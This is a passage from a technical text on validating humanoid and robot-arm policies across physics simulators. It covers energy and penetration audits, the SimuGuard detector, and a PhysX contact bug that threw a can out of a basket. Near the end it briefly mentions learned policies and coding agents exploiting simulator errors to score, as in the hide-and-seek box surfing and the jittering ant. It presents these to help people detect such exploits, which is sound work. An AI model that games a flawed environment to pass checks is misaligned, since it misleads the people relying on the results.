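Humanoid developers now routinely test policies in a second simulator before running them on hardware. In the Booster Lab process, Chen and colleagues train a policy in Isaac Lab, replay it in MuJoCo, and then run it in Webots with the robot model and software interface that the real robot will use. The Webots run can therefore expose software mistakes as well as physics errors. If the policy fails at any stage, including on the robot, the engineers can change the training data, the randomization ranges or the simulator's settings and retrain it.

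The resulting policy walked at up to 1.0 metre per second and ran at up to 2.0 metres per second on the real T1 humanoid. Its hip and knee movements in MuJoCo closely resembled those on the robot at 0.6 and 2.0 metres per second. But the paper does not report how many policies failed in MuJoCo or Webots, or whether any of those would have worked on the robot, so it is unclear how much the checks helped.

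The Booster checks are also less independent of training than they look. The policy learns partly by imitating recorded movements, and some of the candidate recordings come from MuJoCo and Webots, the engines later used to test it. Training may therefore favour movements that work in those engines.

In *Walk the PLANC*, Dai, Compton and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in Isaac Lab to cross stepping stones. The policy learned to follow steps planned by a simple model of walking. The researchers also trained two policies with part of the plan removed. One used a fixed time for every step, and the other had no planned vertical speed for the body at landing. On the hardest stones of uneven height, the full version succeeded in 97% of simulated attempts, compared with 88% for fixed timing and 94% without planned vertical speed. On level stones, all three succeeded almost every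 time.

In a separate MuJoCo simulation with its own settings for contact and motors, the full version crossed a long course of stairs and stones. The policy with fixed timing placed its feet inaccurately and sometimes had both feet off the ground, and the policy without planned vertical speed drifted sideways. Success rates in the training simulator had partly hidden these faults. The MuJoCo evidence is image sequences, without success rates. Only the full version ran on the real robot, so the experiment doesn't show whether the other two would have failed there.

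Policies often pass this test when engineers match the two engines carefully. *UniLab* tested policies in both directions between MuJoCoUni and MotrixSim, and every policy for walking, dancing and a wall flip succeeded in all 100 episodes in both engines. Success dropped noticeably only for a shuttle run.

Carefully matching two simulators takes a lot of work, however. Morgenstein and colleagues complain that settings measured for one simulator may not suit another, so teams focus on a single one they trust. Once it is mature, supporting a second often takes too much work. They call this "simulator lock-in" and argue that it restricts research to what the chosen simulator can do.

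One approach is to deliberately train policies in a chain of simulators. For the Apollo humanoid, engineers trained a first policy with idealised physics in Isaac Lab, then trained a new policy in MuJoCo to copy its motion. A separate network, trained alongside the first policy, linked the two by predicting the robot's next joint positions and foot contacts. Only the movement passed from one simulator to the other, so engineers did not have to calibrate Isaac Lab against the robot. If the first policy had relied on impossibly strong motors, the new policy would have had to produce the same movement with realistic ones or depart from it.

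The first policy never runs unchanged in MuJoCo, so this chain is not a cross-simulator test. The new policy can also learn to exploit MuJoCo's errors, and nobody would notice until it ran on the robot. Running the finished policy in another calibrated engine could catch such an exploit earlier, but it would take the resources that the method is meant to save.

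## Checking simulated episodes for impossible physics

An engineer without a second physics engine can still run a plausibility audit, which searches recorded episodes for events that break physical law, such as energy that no motor supplied or one solid part deep inside another. The audit needs a record of every physics step, because an error that lasts a single step can launch an object between two video frames.

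### Five checks on a recording

An auditor can test a recorded episode in at least five ways:

- Energy: the energy that a robot gains, $\Delta E$, cannot exceed the work its motors do, so $\Delta E \le \int \sum_i \tau_i\,\omega_i\,dt$. Here $\tau_i$ is the torque of motor $i$ and $\omega_i$ is the turning speed of its joint.
- Penetration: the deepest overlap between two parts, $d_{\max}$, should be well below the clearance $c$ that the task depends on, so $d_{\max} \ll c$.
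- Friction: the sideways force at a contact cannot exceed the friction coefficient times the pressing force, so $\sqrt{f_x^2 + f_y^2} \le \mu N$.
- Motor limits: a motor that drives a joint forwards cannot exceed the torque available at that speed, so $|\tau| \le \tau_0\,(1 - |\omega|/\omega_0)$ in the simple motor model used earlier. A servo with a stall torque of 4 newton-metres and a no-load speed of 5 radians per second can deliver at most 2.4 newton-metres at 2 radians per second.
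- Time step: a rerun with a much smaller step should give nearly the same motion. If $x_h$ is the recorded motion with step $h$ and $x_{\text{ref}}$ the motion with the tiny step, the average distance $\lVert x_h - x_{\text{ref}} \rVert$ should be small.

For the energy check, suppose a 12-kilogram robot starts at rest and ends up 0.5 metres higher, moving at 2 metres per second. It has gained

$$\Delta E = mgh + \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 = 12 \times 9.81 \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 12 \times 2^2 \approx 83 \text{ joules}$$

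If a simulated robot gains 83 joules of energy while its motors do 60 joules of work, 23 joules are unexplained. A real robot would need more than 83 joules from its motors to gain the same energy, because it also loses energy to friction and impacts. Before attributing the gap to a simulator error, the auditor has to subtract any energy that came from springs in the legs or from the random shoves that engineers add during training.

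The energy audit works best when done separately for each object, since a total for the whole scene can hide a large error in a small object. *RoboARC* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 90 simulated puzzles for robot arms, treats 0.1 joules of energy beyond the robot's work as a simulator breakdown.

Choosing a limit for penetration is harder. In nine of the puzzle families, the grader rejects a solution if parts overlap by more than 3 millimetres at any moment, or by more than 2 millimetres for a quarter of a second. One family involves driving a bolt into a hole with a clearance of 0.075 millimetres, so an overlap forty times the clearance could pass. Wang and colleagues replayed 84 successful runs on tasks with a known clearance and found 6 in which the overlap exceeded it, including three bolt runs with overlaps of 0.33 to 0.44 millimetres. Their own reference solutions for the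 bolt tasks reached 0.55 millimetres, so MuJoCo's soft contacts are a better explanation for these overlaps than a trick by the agents, but success in the simulated task still doesn't show that a real bolt would fit.

The friction check depends on how the engine divides up the forces. NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Dynamics*, a chapter of the PhysX manual, explains that the engine adds up the pressing forces over a whole patch of contact and splits the total between at most two anchor points. Checking each contact point separately may therefore show violations that come only from this split, so an auditor should add up the forces over the patch first. The value of $\mu$ has to come from measurements of the real surfaces, because a floor with too much grip will pass if the auditor takes $\mu$ from the simulator's settings.

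Erez and colleagues used the time-step check to compare physics engines, with a reference step of 1/64 of a millisecond. They measured only short pieces of motion, restarting from the reference each time, because two simulations that differ slightly may diverge even if both compute the physics correctly, and comparing whole episodes would exaggerate the error. They also simulated a hand gripping an object while the arm swung around, and looked for the largest step at which the hand still held on. It was 16 milliseconds in MuJoCo, 2 in PhysX, 1/4 in ODE and 1/32 in Bullet. Every engine predicted a firm grip when the step was small enough, so the step size caused the drops. With an exploit, the policy would instead succeed at the training step and fail at a smaller one.

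A smaller time step reduces only the errors that come from advancing time in steps. If the simulator leaves out a force, the motion converges to the same wrong result as the step shrinks. PhysX, for example, lets users switch off gyroscopic forces to save computing time.

These checks can also locate a fault. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, start from a list of relations that a correct simulator must satisfy, such as constant energy in a frictionless pendulum or fixed distances between joints. They planted fifteen faults in simulators and, from noise-free recordings, identified the broken relation every time. In all seven cases where a single physical parameter was wrong, such as the mass of a link, they also found which one. The method depends on the list being correct, and a simulator can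 satisfy every relation on it and still have incorrect physics.

### A can thrown out of its basket

A simulator error of this kind can decide whether a robot passes a test. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode from RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots that runs on PhysX. A policy called LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. In one 4-millisecond physics step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure. The simulated can weighs 10 grams, so it gained about 2.4 joules, enough to throw it about 25 metres straight up.

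The researchers found this with SimuGuard, a program that attaches to a benchmark and records every physics step. It looks for contact artifacts, meaning sudden motion that starts at a contact and that neither the robot nor gravity explains. Detection has three stages:

1. SimuGuard looks for an object that touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, moves faster than 0.5 metres per second, and changed speed by at least 0.35 metres per second in one step. That is an acceleration of about nine times gravity. The object must then travel at least 4 centimetres and either fly free or keep colliding violently with its container.
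2. It discards motion that a fall could explain. It compares the object's top speed with $\sqrt{2g\,\Delta z}$, the speed gained by falling freely through the height $\Delta z$ that the object has dropped, and keeps the event only if the ratio exceeds 1.5. After a 20-centimetre drop, for instance, the object must exceed about 3 metres per second.
3. It discards motion that the robot passed on through another body, as when the robot shoves a basket with bread inside. The object must move at least 1.5 times as fast as whatever carried it.

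The gravity stage does most of the filtering. In a task where a robot drops bottles into a bin, it correctly removed all 20 events that the speed rule had flagged. In 60 episodes from six other tasks, it raised the number of verdicts that matched those of human judges from 39 to 58.

SimuGuard replays the episode to find out whether an artifact decided the result. It rebuilds the scene and applies the recorded motor commands from the first step, because PhysX cannot exactly restore a saved state in which bodies are touching. Replays of 96 failed episodes matched the recordings to the last digit. Even when the motion matches, the replay must also restore how far the robot was told to open its gripper, because RoboTwin's success test uses that value. Without it, replays reproduced the outcome of only 7 of 12 episodes in a bowl-stacking task.

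They then replayed the failures in the can task with one setting changed from 0.1 seconds before the artifact. The first row of the table caps the separation speed, which is how fast PhysX may push overlapping bodies apart:

| Change | Failures that became successes | Can's typical top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Separation speed capped at 1 m/s | 18 of 21 | 1.39 m/s |
| Can ten times heavier | 14 of 21 | 3.72 m/s |
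| More solver passes per step | 12 of 21 | 11.20 m/s |

The can's speed is better evidence than the number of successes, because only the cap kept the can slow. Whether the can flew out depended on tiny details, so almost any change turned some failures into successes. When the researchers let the policy itself take over one second before the artifact, with the physics unchanged, 10 of the 21 failures became successes.

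Artifacts were common in five tasks that involve putting objects into thin-walled containers or stacking bowls. LingBot-VA failed 44 of 260 episodes in these tasks, and 40 of the failures contained an artifact. In its other 45 tasks, only 12 of 146 failures did. A second policy, HyVLA, had artifacts in 6 of its 10 failures in the five tasks. RoboTwin's scripted demonstration involves no learning and receives the exact positions of the objects, so it could not have been exploiting the simulator or misreading its images. It still failed the can task 22 times. Sixteen of those failures contained an artifact, and 13 became successes under the cap.

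### An overlap that did not exist

In each artifact of the can task, PhysX reported that the can was deep inside the basket wall. The median reported overlap across 99 artifacts was 21.5 millimetres, although the can had moved less than a millimetre in that step. In the episode described above, the two pieces were 21 millimetres apart, but PhysX reported an overlap of 27.5 millimetres.

Zhou and colleagues traced the false contact to one fixed number. PhysX measures the distance between two convex pieces with an algorithm called GJK, which closes in on the nearest points through a series of triangles. A triangle so thin that it is almost a line gives unreliable results, so the engine discards a triangle with corners $a$, $b$ and $c$ if

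$$|ab \times ac|^2 \le 2^{-23}$$

with lengths in metres. The left side is four times the square of the triangle's area, so the rule discards small triangles as well as thin ones. A right triangle with two 18-millimetre sides gives about $1.05 \times 10^{-7}$, just under the threshold of $1.19 \times 10^{-7}$, although its shape is perfectly good. Small pieces of a thin wall produce such triangles. The search then stops early with the wrong nearest points, and the engine measures from the wrong face of one piece. It reports the gap plus the thickness of that piece as an overlap.

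PhysX then removes the whole overlap in one step. Moving 21.5 millimetres in 4 milliseconds takes a speed of

$$v = \frac{d}{h} = \frac{0.0215}{0.004} \approx 5.4 \text{ metres per second}$$

which is close to the 4.4 metres per second by which the can's velocity typically changed.

RoboTwin used PhysX 5.3.1. Version 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to $2^{-46}$, about eight million times smaller. When the researchers fed recorded positions to the contact code with the new threshold, all 20 false contacts they had traced disappeared and 4 real ones kept their depth. They then changed the threshold in RoboTwin's simulator and reran the policies on the five tasks. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 in the original simulator, and its episodes with artifacts fell from 12 to none. Its success rate on 39 other tasks did not change.

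Taken by itself, LingBot-VA's gain could be luck. Its two runs shared 83 starting scenes, and it succeeded on 8 of them only in the repaired simulator and on 2 only in the original. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. The larger test of HyVLA is more convincing. In 200 episodes per simulator, HyVLA succeeded 179 times in the original and 196 times in the repaired one, and the number of episodes with artifacts fell from 30 to none.

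### The cost of capping the separation speed

Capping the speed at which the engine separates overlapping objects makes it throw them less often but does not remove the false contact. Zhou and colleagues placed the simulated can in 300 positions where it overlapped its basket and counted how often the engine threw it out. PhysX threw the can out in 91% of cases with RoboTwin's settings, 65% with a cap of 1 metre per second and none with a cap of 0.1 metres per second. MuJoCo, which spreads the correction over many steps, threw it out in 5% of cases.

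The cap also helps when the overlap is real. In one test, a heavy cube landed on a light one and sank 32 millimetres into it. PhysX then pushed the light cube away at 63 metres per second. The new threshold made no difference in this test, because the engine had measured the overlap correctly.

But keeping the cap on for whole episodes made some tasks harder. LingBot-VA's successes in the can task rose from 67 to 81 of 90, but in another basket task, Place Object Basket, they fell from 18 to 10 of 20, and HyVLA's fell from 19 of 20 to 10 of 22. The researchers say only that the cap changes the task. A likely reason for the drops is that the cap applied to every body, including the robot's fingers. Fingers that close on an object or lift it press slightly into it, and the engine has to push the object out as fast as the fingers move. The Unity game engine's documentation for a similar setting,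 *Physics.defaultMaxDepenetrationVelocity*, warns that very small values can leave bodies overlapping.

To estimate corrected scores from old recordings, Zhou and colleagues therefore capped only the ejected object, and only from 0.1 seconds before the artifact to 0.2 seconds after it. The same cap changed no outcome in 133 episodes without artifacts. It turned 21 of LingBot-VA's 40 affected failures into successes and 10 of its 19 affected successes into failures, which raised its success rate from 83.1% to 87.3%. This is a conservative estimate compared with the 98% in the repaired simulator, because the replayed robot repeats its recorded movements and cannot react to a can that is now somewhere else.

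### Comparison with a real robot

The repair also brought the simulated ranking of five policies closer to their ranking on hardware. The researchers retrained each policy on 100 real demonstrations per task and gave it 30 attempts on a two-armed robot, ten in each of three tasks:

| Policy | Original simulator | Repaired simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 89 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 24 of 30 |
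| InternVLA-A1 | 86 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 23 of 30 |
| LingBot-VLA | 82 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 21 of 30 |
| HyVLA | 90 of 100 | 94 of 100 | 20 of 30 |
| StarVLA | 60 of 100 | 71 of 100 | 10 of 30 |

The original simulator ranked HyVLA first, although it came fourth on the robot. The rank correlation with the real results rose from 0.40 to 0.97. These figures are less precise than they look, because the top four policies differ by only four real successes, and another 30 attempts each could easily reorder them. The real tasks also differed from the simulated ones, and the policies had extra training on real recordings.

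A larger comparison found no such improvement. On RoboDojo, another PhysX benchmark, removing the estimated artifacts from 2,880 episodes did not change the ranking of eight policies, so the rank correlation with published real-robot success rates stayed at 0.81. Many of these policies scored below 6% in simulation, and an artifact matters only in an episode that would otherwise have succeeded.

### Stuck objects and false alarms

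SimuGuard's main detector looks for fast motion, so it can miss an object that moves slowly in an impossible way. While reviewing episodes from the benchmark RoboLab, the researchers noticed a remote control that stayed attached to an open gripper. So they wrote a second rule, which flags an episode if, half a second after the gripper opens, an object touches only the fingers and then travels at least 10 centimetres with them.

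The rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes. The researchers watched 20 of these and found that in 10 the object stuck to the gripper or passed through it. In one, a drill hung from a single finger beyond the edge of a table. They have not found the cause. Only 5 of the 179 episodes counted as successes, so the sticking rarely helped a policy.

A third error occurred before the policies moved. In LIBERO, a benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, 650 of the 2,000 stored starting positions place objects up to 38 millimetres inside the floor or table. MuJoCo pushes the objects out at up to 1.8 metres per second, but they come to rest before the policy acts, and the scores hardly change.

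The main detector's accuracy varied widely between benchmarks. Five robotics engineers, without knowing where the clips came from, judged the motion physically impossible in 37 of 40 flagged clips from the can task and in none of 20 others chosen to be difficult. One reviewer found real artifacts in an estimated 26% of flagged episodes on RoboLab and 30% on RoboDojo. Many false alarms came from a shelf rack sliding on a table and from fruit that started inside its plate. The reviewer found one missed artifact, the remote control, in 200 unflagged episodes.

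Simpler rules did worse than SimuGuard on RoboLab episodes. Zhou and colleagues tested a rule based only on the deepest penetration, set to flag the same share of episodes as SimuGuard. Of its flags, 13% were right, compared with 26% for SimuGuard, and it caught 34% of the real artifacts, compared with 84%. A rule based on top speed fell in between. With any of these methods, a person still has to watch the flagged episodes before anyone changes a score.

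### Artifacts in successful episodes

The artifacts in RoboTwin mostly hurt the policies. In the five container tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 19 of 59 episodes with an artifact (32%) and in 197 of 201 without one (98%). A policy that exploited a simulator error would succeed more often when the error occurred. The cylinders that ended up inside the container wall in Bullet are an example of such an exploit.

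The same simulator error can help or hurt a policy, depending on the task. Sixteen of LingBot-VA's successes in the can task contained an artifact. In some of them, the can flew up and landed back in the basket. If the task had been to throw the can as far as possible, training by reward could have taught a policy to wedge it against the thin wall. An audit for exploits should therefore begin with the successful episodes.

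Wang and colleagues replayed 250 successful runs from their study, in which agents wrote programs to control a robot. In one version of the test, the agents could read the simulator's code and reset it at will, which gave them ample opportunity to look for errors. Very short solutions may be shortcuts, so the replays included all 87 successful runs with simulator access, in the puzzle families replayed, that took less than a tenth as long as the reference solution. The deepest overlap between objects in any run was 2.13 millimetres, about the same as in the reference solutions. It occurred in one of the short runs, but their median overlap was 0.12 millimetres, compared with 0.29 for all 250 runs. The researchers found no simulator breakdown, although they ran the full energy check on only 119 runs.

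### Exploits that pass the checks

A recorded episode can obey every physical law the auditor checks and still be unrealistic. For example, a frictionless joint or a motor that responds instantly breaks no physical law. The six-legged robot and the bounding Go2 could therefore pass the energy check in simulation, even though the simulated robots were easier to control than the real ones.

Other exploits would pass for more specific reasons:

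- The hide-and-seek agents pushed themselves along on boxes with a force that belonged to their permitted actions. If the auditor counts that force as the agent's own work, the energy balances.
- Habitat moves its robots without computing forces, so an auditor has no forces or motor torques to check when a robot slides along a wall. Comparing each commanded step with the resulting movement would reveal the sliding.
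- A camera policy can rely on a rendered shadow while every object moves correctly.
- A learned simulator may predict positions and speeds but no contact forces, so an auditor can check its predicted motion but not the friction.
- The jittering ant moved by many small pushes from the floor, each probably too slight for SimuGuard's speed limits. It might also pass an energy check, because its motors were working hard throughout.

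Auditors can also search for errors that no policy has found yet. Wang and colleagues ran 46,662 episodes designed to break their simulator. In these episodes, the robot pulled, rammed and threw parts, shook at up to 20 cycles per second or followed commands that a search program had optimised to cause a breakdown. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) describes an AI agent that tries to break a simulation using only movements the robot is allowed to make. The agent found a real defect in about three quarters of 25 simulations, and another agent then repaired each defect and replayed the steps that had exposed it.

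One defect from the same project would have passed all five checks. In a welding simulation, the physics engine correctly moved a loose bracket, but the program that computed heat kept a copy of the bracket in its starting position. The robot could therefore weld the bracket at its starting position even after it had moved.
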